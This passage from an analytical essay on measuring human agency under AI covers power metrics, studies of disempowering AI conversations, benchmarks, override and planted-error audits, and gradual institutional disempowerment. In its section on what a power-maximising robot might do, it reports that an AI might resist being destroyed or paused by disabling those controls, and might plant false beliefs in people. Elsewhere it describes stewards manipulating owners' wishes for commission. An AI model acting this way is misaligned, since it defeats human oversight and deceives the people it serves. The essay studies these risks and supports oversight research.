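| 4 bits and 0 bits | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

With ξ = 1, the equal pair gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1. The unequal pair gives 1/16 + 1, so P is slightly below 0. Both pairs have 4 bits in total, but the equal pair has the higher aggregate for every permitted value of ξ.

The value of ξ matters more when one person loses her last bit. Suppose two residents have 1 bit each, and one of them drops to 0. If ξ is 1 or more, no gain by the other can make up for this. If ξ is 0.5, raising the other to 3 bits more than makes up for it. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights. Someone who rejects that idea could choose a lower ξ and reach the opposite conclusion from the same data, so anyone who publishes an aggregate should state the value used.

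P is also a poor way to compare towns of different sizes. With ξ = 1, a town of one resident with 2 bits has a P of 2, while a town of 1,000 residents with 2 bits each has a P of about −8. The larger town's P is lower because the formula adds a term for each person, even though nobody there has less power.

Individual scores can also leave out what people can do only together. Heitzig and Potham mention that researchers could calculate the power of groups to attain shared goals. This would bring the calculation closer to the study of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle an outcome if all their members agree.

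### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, points out that a remote control for the universe wouldn't give someone much power if they didn't know what the buttons did. Suppose the remote has 16 buttons, each of which fulfils a different goal, and the person may press one. Their empowerment is 4 bits whether or not the buttons are labelled, because empowerment depends only on what the buttons do.

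Heitzig and Potham's measure works better in this case. With labels, she can attain any of the 16 goals for certain and has 4 bits of power. Without labels, she has a 1 in 16 chance of attaining whichever goal she pursues. The squared chances for the 16 goals add up to 1/16, which gives −4 bits. If her current situation counts as one more goal, the sum is 1 + 1/16 and her power is 0.09 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) found in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, that a robot maximising their measure would generally label its buttons if it expected people to use the labels well. It would also avoid offering too many options. Suppose a resident picks the cheese she wants 53% of the time from a list of 19, but only 34% of the time from a list of 40. Her power is 2.4 bits with the shorter list and 2.2 bits with the longer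 one.

### Wishes that somebody else has shaped

Neither measure shows where a person's wishes came from. Suppose a steward will book any of 16 holidays for its owner, but spends the year praising a resort that pays it a commission, and she always asks for that resort. She still has 4 bits of power over her holidays, the same as if the steward had never mentioned the resort, because the calculation includes what would happen if she wanted any of the other 15.

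Foster describes two ways of interfering with Jill's career. Society might remove engineering from her options, or a village chieftain might pressure her into adopting his preferences. Heitzig and Potham's measure would detect the removal as long as engineering was on the list of goals, but it could miss the pressure if engineering stayed open to her.

The same feature protects the measure from adaptive preferences. A resident who has learned to want only what her steward provides does not score higher for being satisfied. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence of how stewards influence what residents want, perhaps from comparing requests by residents whose stewards earn commission from different resorts.

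Dependence on someone's goodwill also has little effect on the score. Suppose a company's stewards would fulfil any of four goals, but there is a 1% chance that the company will stop taking instructions. Each C is 0.99, so a resident has 1.97 bits instead of 2. Pettit would still call her unfree. A researcher could show how much she depends on the company by repeating the calculation as if the company had stopped taking instructions.

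### Choosing the goals and the model

The result can depend on how the goals are listed. Suppose a resident can have any of 60 dinners and can also move house, change doctor, move her savings or dismiss her steward. If the list counts these as 64 separate goals, and she is certain to achieve whichever she chooses, she has 6 bits. Losing the four larger options reduces this only to 5.91. If the list instead has a single entry for "a dinner she likes", the same loss reduces her total from 2.32 bits to 0.

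Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest avoiding a list by treating every state in the model as a possible goal. I think this only moves the problem from the list to the model. A model that distinguishes 60 dinners but only two kinds of pension will still give far more weight to dinner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the measure could manipulate the choice of goals, so the steward's maker shouldn't write the list.

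The model of human behaviour matters just as much. If a researcher assumes that residents read and understand a 30-page menu of settings, the residents may appear certain to attain any of four goals, which is 2 bits. If they actually find the right setting only half the time, they have 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

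### What a robot might do to raise the score

Heitzig and Potham also list side effects that might follow if an AI tried to increase human power as they measure it:

- It might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by doing research whose results only it could understand.
- It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals.
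- It might refuse to let people destroy it, or sometimes even pause it, because they would lose its help.
- It might move power from some people to others, or from one time to another.
- It might let people become dependent on it, unless its designers made it allow for its own failure.

In one model of an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables both if people rely on it heavily or are too likely to pause it.

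Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that the effects they list are undesirable, since each would occur only when it increased aggregate human power. I think at least two of them are undesirable for anyone measuring agency. A resident with false beliefs about her neighbours understands less of what is happening to her, and one who can't switch off her steward can't withdraw the delegation. Either resident's score could still rise. A survey team should therefore check separately whether residents understand what is happening to them and whether they can withdraw delegation, and be suspicious of scores from any company that trains its stewards to raise them.

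### What researchers can calculate today

Exact calculation works only for small models. Even in the maze, an agent with five possible actions has 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. Researchers estimate empowerment in larger settings by sampling, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does in its grids. Heitzig and Potham plan a further paper on estimating their measure at a larger scale.

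Their 2025 experiment had one simulated human, one robot and a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a place the human might want to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without learning which square the human was trying to reach. This shows that the measure can guide a robot in a very simple world, but not that it gives accurate scores for people in the real world.

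The two measures are not interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 50,000 random situations, using a score based on individual power. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test favoured agreement because every possible outcome was also a goal, so nobody could have control that was useless to them.

They also derived a figure that an operator could calculate from records of real use. It is a minimum for how much the outcome reveals about the goal someone was pursuing. If p is how often people get what they pursue and q is how often they would get it by chance, the minimum is:

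p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are four equally likely goals and each episode fulfils exactly one, so q is 25%. If residents get the goal they pursue 90% of the time (p), the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. But a steward that always fulfilled one of the other three goals would still score 0.42 bits, because the outcome would show one goal that its owner did not want. An operator should therefore also publish p.

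The survey team could also estimate individual power without modelling the whole town. It might list eight goals for residents' savings, ask a sample of households to pursue each one and record how often they succeed. If they succeed 90% of the time with four of the goals and 30% with the other four, the squared chances add up to 3.6, which gives a score of 1.85 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3.6). Publishing all eight percentages would let readers who disagree with the list drop some goals and recalculate the score.

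## Reading agency from records of AI use and human approval

Records of AI use and human approval show what people did, whereas questionnaires depend on what people notice about their own lives, and calculated scores depend on a model of what people could do. AI companies store conversations between users and assistants, and many offices log which of a machine's recommendations an official approved. These records are hard to interpret because someone in full control of a machine and someone who has stopped paying attention can leave the same record.

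### Conversations that could disempower someone

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

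In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, it might write one that doesn't match her position.

"Situationally" means within the person's circumstances, whatever they are. Even a prisoner can understand his position and act on his own values. In the town with AI stewards, a resident might know that the clinic deals only with stewards and reluctantly use hers. She would not be situationally disempowered, although she has lost an option, so the definition covers only part of agency.

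Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering in itself either. Someone with GPS, for example, may no longer be able to navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. That rule is sensible for a single conversation but too lenient for a study of long-term dependence. A resident who has forgotten how to manage money may act on her values every day through a good AI steward, but she can no longer safely dismiss it.

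A transcript rarely reveals what a person values. If a man asks Claude for a message ending his relationship and answers "perfect, I'll send this", a researcher can't tell whether the message expresses his feelings. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment, which they call disempowerment potential. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient loses anything depends on how the doctor uses that control.

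AI models did the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each part of the definition. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, for example, and confirming a user's delusion was severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

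| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common risk at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level, perhaps because many people ask an assistant what to do about one important matter but few hand over most of their decisions.

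Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary gives somewhat higher figures for the first three, at 9.5%, 5.6% and 6.2%.) Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, the overall average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks about her marriage.

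Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual loss, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant, and people with a false belief don't know it is false.

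The ratings are also imprecise. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Even infrequent errors matter when the thing measured is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate.

The researchers also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. A woman who asks one question about her marriage each evening for a year might never have a conversation that looks severe. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that shows users how often they ask AI subjective questions about their own lives, and how this has changed. Many were surprised and planned to cut back, though 7 of 52 wanted to use AI more and 6 did not intend to change.

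### Rising rates and favourable reviews

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change by rating over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

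The researchers could not establish why the rates rose. People discussed high-risk topics more often, but the rates also rose within those topics. The increase roughly followed the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to talk about personal troubles.

The mix of people who leave feedback may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 30 (3%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the same 30 conversations are 4.3% of the remaining 700, although nobody is at greater risk.

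The thumbs data are also evidence about how satisfaction relates to agency. For all three parts of the definition, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. People therefore seem to notice some losses of agency when they regret what they did, but not losses that change what they believe.

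Training an assistant only to earn good ratings might therefore make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. Although users apparently prefer such replies, choosing the answers the model scored highest barely changed how often they occurred.

### Testing the assistant instead of the user

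A researcher can avoid using private conversations by testing how assistants respond to invented users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) does this for six kinds of behaviour, with 500 tests of each. The table gives the average scores of 25 models.

| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above something like money | 42.1% |
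| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
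| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the tests and another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers. Each answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a figure keeps falling, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving her nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for giving her no way to continue learning. The deductions came to 18 points, so it scored 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested a small experiment and scored 10.

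Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They scored 59.5% for deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8% for xAI's models. xAI's models did relatively well at respecting odd values and correcting false claims. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

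Some of the scoring rules are open to dispute. An assistant that declines to choose between two jobs for a user gets a high score, but a person who understands both offers and wants someone else to choose may be exercising her agency by delegating. The odd-values test is easier to defend because it resembles a check on responsiveness, and an assistant that follows only sensible wishes isn't really responding to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as a ranking or a target.

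People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people scored 900 of the answers, o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. One person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a group of raters, but the group's average hides a lot of disagreement.

The newest models in the published results are GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all from 2025. Later models appear to have no published scores, so the benchmark can't show how the assistants of late 2026 behave. Another benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also found relatively low scores for user agency. Every model failed its criterion on intruding into users' planning, but its developers want to check the scoring before they attribute the failures to the models.

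### Gains that users report

Many people who use AI heavily think it has given them more agency. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a study funded by Google, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. In the spring of 2025 the main participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work.

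Participants described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and coping with institutions. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using AI, he felt able to judge whether a clinician was worth consulting. For some, the gains outweighed serious errors. A business owner kept using a chatbot even though, ten hours before a meeting, it had failed to deliver the investor presentation it had promised her.

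Several participants also worried about losing abilities. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Participants reported gains in dealing with institutions least often, and they generally did not feel that AI gave them more influence over the job market, government or the technology itself. A resident of the town might likewise feel far more capable in her own affairs but have no say over the stewards' contract.

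Beacock and colleagues found the largest reported gains among people whose lives were unstable. One woman had lost a parent, was estranged from friends and worked several jobs. She credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with vulnerable users had more disempowerment potential, and they treated an assistant telling someone to end a relationship as a warning sign. The same conversation could therefore count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other.

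Both could be right, because someone with little support has the most to gain from good advice and the fewest people to warn her about bad advice. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to ask her again a year later whether she still endorsed the decision, and check independently whether the chatbot had given her an accurate picture. Beacock and colleagues measured only perceived gains in a small group chosen for its heavy use of AI, so their results don't show how common real gains are.

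### How much of the work people keep

At work, researchers can ask how a person and a machine share a task. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, proposed the Human Agency Scale for this:

| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
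| H4 | The AI can't complete the task without human input |
| H5 | The AI needs continuous human involvement |

A survey asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers were positive about handing over 46.1% of the tasks completely, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they were positive about handing over only 17.1%. Equal partnership (H3) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5.

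Workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for more human agency, but the survey question doesn't quite support that, because it asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An accountant who wants to stop checking invoices might still answer H4 because she expects the AI to make mistakes. The separate question about handing tasks over is better evidence of what workers wanted.

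The researchers say that higher levels aren't inherently better, and the scale measures involvement more than control. A clerk who must type a code every ten seconds to keep a machine running is at H5 but decides nothing. A manager who sets the machine's goals on Monday and can stop it at any time might be at H1 for the rest of the week.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. People led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked mostly or entirely alone (H1 or H2) in 18.2%. The H1 or H2 share was 58.7% for making presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. In nearly every kind of task, though, some people kept control and others gave it up.

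The medical figure is less reassuring when compared with the earlier Claude study, in which health was among the riskiest topics. A patient can lead an entire conversation and still come away with a false belief about her illness, so knowing who led the conversation isn't enough to tell whether it distorted her judgement.

The 2026 figures also leave out products in which Claude works independently for longer, such as Claude Code, where people probably delegate more. The researchers checked their rating instructions on only ten conversations for each feature, revising them until the AI's labels matched human ones on those same conversations, so the large differences between tasks are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

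### Why the amount of AI use is a poor measure

Counting how much people use AI is much easier than rating conversations. Anthropic, for example, reports that its staff use Claude in 60% of their work and feel 50% more productive. These figures don't show whether the staff have more or less control over their work. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people would not necessarily be disempowered even if everyone used AI to write all their code. The post suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews.

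Two residents of the town show how misleading usage counts can be. One sends her steward 40 requests a day, using rules she wrote and revises every month. The other consults his once a year about whether to sell his house, and does whatever it says. Measured by requests, she depends on AI 14,600 times as much as he does, but he has given up the more important decision.

A person's usage records also miss the effects of AI that other people use. A bank's system can turn down a woman's loan application, for example, without her using AI at all. Task results can mislead too. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Combodied Agents* that AI may improve a document while leaving its author with less understanding of it. A researcher who collected only the documents would record the improvement and miss the loss of understanding.

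Usage figures are still worth keeping because they help the survey team decide what to investigate. If the share of residents who ask their steward for medical advice rises from 10% to 80% in a year, the team should find out whether residents can still see a doctor without going through the steward.

### Ten overrides in a thousand

In many workplaces, machines recommend and people approve. The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the human in charge rejects or changes. Suppose that stewards in the town recommend how much home care each applicant should get, and an official must approve each recommendation. She overrides 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. At least three situations would produce that figure:

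| | Machine's errors | Errors she rejects | Good recommendations she rejects | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful official | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor machine, inattentive official | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Good machine, confused official | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because an official who rejects 300 recommendations might be correcting a faulty system or ignoring a reliable one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections aren't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

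*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI writes and tests, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong isn't really reviewing its decisions. But matching rates don't prove that someone is reviewing them. The confused official made 10 overrides and the machine made 10 errors, but the official overrode the wrong cases.

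### Planting known errors

A better test is to give the official some recommendations known to be wrong. The office mixes 50 of these fake recommendations in with the 1,000 real ones, makes them look the same, and cancels any fake ones she approves before they affect anyone. If she rejects 12 of the 50, her catch rate is 24%.

With only 50 planted errors, chance could have moved the 24% figure quite a lot. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. Even at the top of that range, she would miss more than six in ten errors. The office should publish the interval along with the figure.

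The catch rate also makes the override rate more informative. If all 10 of her overrides of real recommendations were correct, and she catches real errors as often as planted ones, the machine made about 42 errors (10 divided by 0.24) and about 32 got through. Across the catch rate's interval, the estimated total ranges from 27 to 70 errors.

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the test must also include recommendations known to be correct. If she rejects 12 of 50 wrong recommendations and 11 of 50 correct ones, she can barely tell them apart. If she rejects the same 12 wrong ones but none of the correct ones, she is cautious about objecting but can recognize some errors.

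Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that they can make reviewers look better than they are. For example, a tester might enter an impossible age, while the machine's real mistake is to misjudge how far an applicant can walk. The best planted errors therefore copy mistakes the machine has made. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If the machine makes 42 errors in 1,000 recommendations, adding 50 more raises the share of wrong recommendations from about 4% to 9%, which may make the official more alert than usual. Spreading the planted errors over several months would reduce this effect.

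Beliefs about the machine may affect how closely people check it. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which reviewers were told how often a draft was likely to contain an error. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told the rate was 3% although it was actually 30%, but always looked something up when told the true rate. These reviewers were apparently AI models, so the result is only a reason to run the same test on people.

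Catching an error is useful only if someone then acts on it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also proposes planting errors, but a commenter on it objects that such tests ignore institutional incentives. An official may recognise a mistake but approve it to avoid liability, or report it and wait months for an answer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If an official rejects 10 recommendations and her manager restores 9, her catch rate greatly overstates her control.

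### Time per decision

The office's log can also show how long the official spends on each case. If a careful review takes 6 minutes, she can do 80 in an eight-hour day. If the log shows 400 approvals a day, she has an average of 72 seconds for each, which is too little for a careful review, however skilled or well-intentioned she is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how, when the workload exceeds reviewers' capacity, real review stops but approvals continue at the usual pace, so the institution seems to work normally.

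A long average time is weaker evidence, because the official may have left a case open during lunch, or spent 20 minutes on a few cases and 5 seconds on the others. The office should look at the spread of times and check whether difficult cases take longer than easy ones. An experienced official might also work fast and well, so the office should consider the times together with the catch rate.

Seeing the machine's answer first can change a reviewer's own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's and give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that somebody audit a sample of their agreements.

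Recording judgements in this order gives a useful measure of deference. Suppose the official's first judgement differs from the machine's in 20 of 100 cases, and she then switches to its answer in 18 of them. Her override rate is 2%, whether or not the switches were correct. If an auditor finds that the machine was right in 17 of the 18, she is learning from it, but if it was right in only 6, she is giving up good judgements.

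### When overseers lose their skills

An official can spot a machine's mistakes only if she knows how to do the work, and she may get worse at the work when the machine does most of it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of this at four Polish clinics. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

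The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients, or a heavier workload, could explain some of the fall. The fall is still worrying because a doctor who finds fewer growths without the AI is also less able to notice when the AI misses one.

Some skills may fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. When flying by hand, the pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. An overseer needs much the same abilities as these last three, since she has to know what should be happening and notice when it isn't.

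*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the machine, and that somebody periodically tests how many planted errors they catch unaided. Each test needs more than 50 errors. If the official catches 20 of 50 one year and 12 of 50 the next, her rate falls from 40% to 24%, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from about −2 to 34 percentage points, so chance could explain it. With 200 errors each year and the same rates, the interval would be about 7 to 25 points, and the office could be fairly confident that her skill had declined.

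An official who started after the stewards arrived may never have decided a case alone. Her score could stay level for years because she had no skill to lose. The office should also compare its reviewers with a fixed standard, such as the share of errors caught by people who still do the work by hand, while there are enough of them left to test.

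## Measuring whether people still steer their institutions

An official may catch every error her office's machine makes and still have no say in the office's policy. Similarly, each of the town's residents might be able to change any order her steward places, spot its mistakes and switch it off, even if the residents together can no longer change what the council does.

This loss barely changes individual scores, because each person has little influence over a collective decision to begin with. Suppose the 1,000 residents vote on a proposal that needs 501 votes, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. One resident's vote changes the result about 2.5% of the time. If the company that runs the stewards makes the decision instead, each resident loses only that 2.5% chance, but the residents as a group lose the complete control they had.

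### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. The paper holds that these institutions currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't treat people too badly without harming themselves. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than voting, and that we may overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

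A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to pay. Soldiers and police may also protect citizens by refusing orders to attack the people they come from. Both protections weaken if machines do most of the work and police the streets. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

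*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly well off by world standards but have little say in government. These two countries are better examples of high welfare with low agency.

The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out with their communities. If AI systems write and spread most stories, songs and news, harmful ideas could survive without that check. Sharma and colleagues link this argument to individual conversations, suggesting that teams of people and AI might produce work that doesn't reflect the people's values, yet outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster.

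Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud said such a period might last a long time, with people enjoying "our luxury apartments" until land or energy became scarce and they had to compete with machines for it. Life satisfaction surveys taken during that period would give no warning that people were losing influence.

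Some remedies could also make the problem worse. A state that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income keeps its citizens fed, but leaves them reliant on a government that no longer needs them.

### Would loyal AI systems prevent this?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online post, accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they don't need. But it finds little reason to think the leaders of states and AI companies would lose power too, as long as their AI systems do what they want. An owner whose AI invests her money still collects the profits. A president with a loyal AI could ask it whether she is losing control and what to do about it. On this view, the danger is a few people holding most of the power, rather than everyone losing it to machines.

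Defenders of the original argument reply that a ministry's AI systems may serve the ministry rather than the minister, who would simply approve what the ministry was already going to do. For example, the British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. Competition could also push leaders to hand decisions to AI even if they see the danger, because rivals who do will act faster. Duvenaud compares today's owners with the English aristocracy, who had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

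Duvenaud's other comparison, to kings who became figureheads, is weaker. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost power to opponents who took it by force and executed them, not through a slow drift that nobody noticed, and later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. The reply about ministries is stronger, but it depends on whose instructions the AI systems follow, which researchers can investigate by finding out who can change those instructions.

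Both sides expect most citizens to lose influence if nothing is done, but they disagree about whether anybody gains it. A useful measure therefore has to record who holds power as well as how much the public has left.

### Which indicators track influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each kind of institution. Many of these would measure how far AI has spread rather than how much influence people have lost.

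| Proposed indicator | Data available now | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic** | | |
| Labour's share of GDP | National accounts | How much the economy needs workers, which is one source of influence |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard series | Spread |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | No regular data | Spread, unless researchers also record who could reverse the decisions |
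| Spending by AI without supervision | No regular data | Direct control over money, though the AI may be following its owner's wishes |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Company accounts, but no agreed way to classify industries | Mostly spread |
| **Cultural** | | |
| Share of popular content made by people or by AI | Occasional estimates | Spread |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys and studies of company records | Spread, with some evidence of influence over users |
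| Changes in how ideas pass between people | Separate studies, no regular series | Possibly influence, if researchers can trace where ideas start |
| AI's ability to persuade, stir emotions or create ideologies | Laboratory tests, mainly of persuasion | AI's potential influence over people |
| **Political** | | |
| Complexity of legislation | The published text of laws | Whether people can understand the law, which they need to do to influence it |
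| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Partial lists of the systems that governments use | Spread |
| Whether voting and other democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Democracy indices and studies of opinion and policy | Influence |

Labour's share of GDP is the best established of the economic figures. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A sharp fall in labour's share would be a warning that employers need people less. Consumer spending is less informative in a town with stewards. If a steward buys whatever earns it a commission, the purchase still counts as household spending, so the figure could stay at 70% after people had stopped choosing what they buy.

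The share of content made by AI has a similar weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* distinguishes an artist who can realise a particular vision from someone who prompts an AI and picks among the results. Both might publish a picture made entirely by AI, so the measure would not distinguish them. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* at least makes this limit clear, since its stated aim is to monitor "AI's growing influence" rather than what people can still do.

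The last political indicator comes closest to measuring influence, and researchers have worked on it for decades. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay that doubts whether institutions serve people well even now, cites research by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared American public opinion with government policy on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that majorities who disagree with economic elites or organised interests generally lose. Ordinary citizens often got the policies they wanted, but largely because richer people wanted them too, so getting those policies doesn't show that ordinary citizens had influence.

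The finding is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since people with little influence can still lose what they have. But it means researchers need a baseline from before AI became common. Otherwise they might blame AI for a loss of influence that happened in the 1980s.

Democracy indices also make it hard to identify causes. The number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion in 2024, or from 52% to 28% of the world's population, according to figures from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute in Sweden, cited in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*. V-Dem's 2026 report, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), calls the speed of democracy's dismantling in the United States "unprecedented in modern history". These are large losses of influence, but most of the fall since 2016 came before governments relied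 much on advanced AI.

International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes another regular set of measures, which covers many attributes of democracy in each country. An index like this can also miss the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country could hold fair elections and score well for them while its parliament passed laws that AI systems drafted and no member had time to read.

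### Counting decisive coalitions

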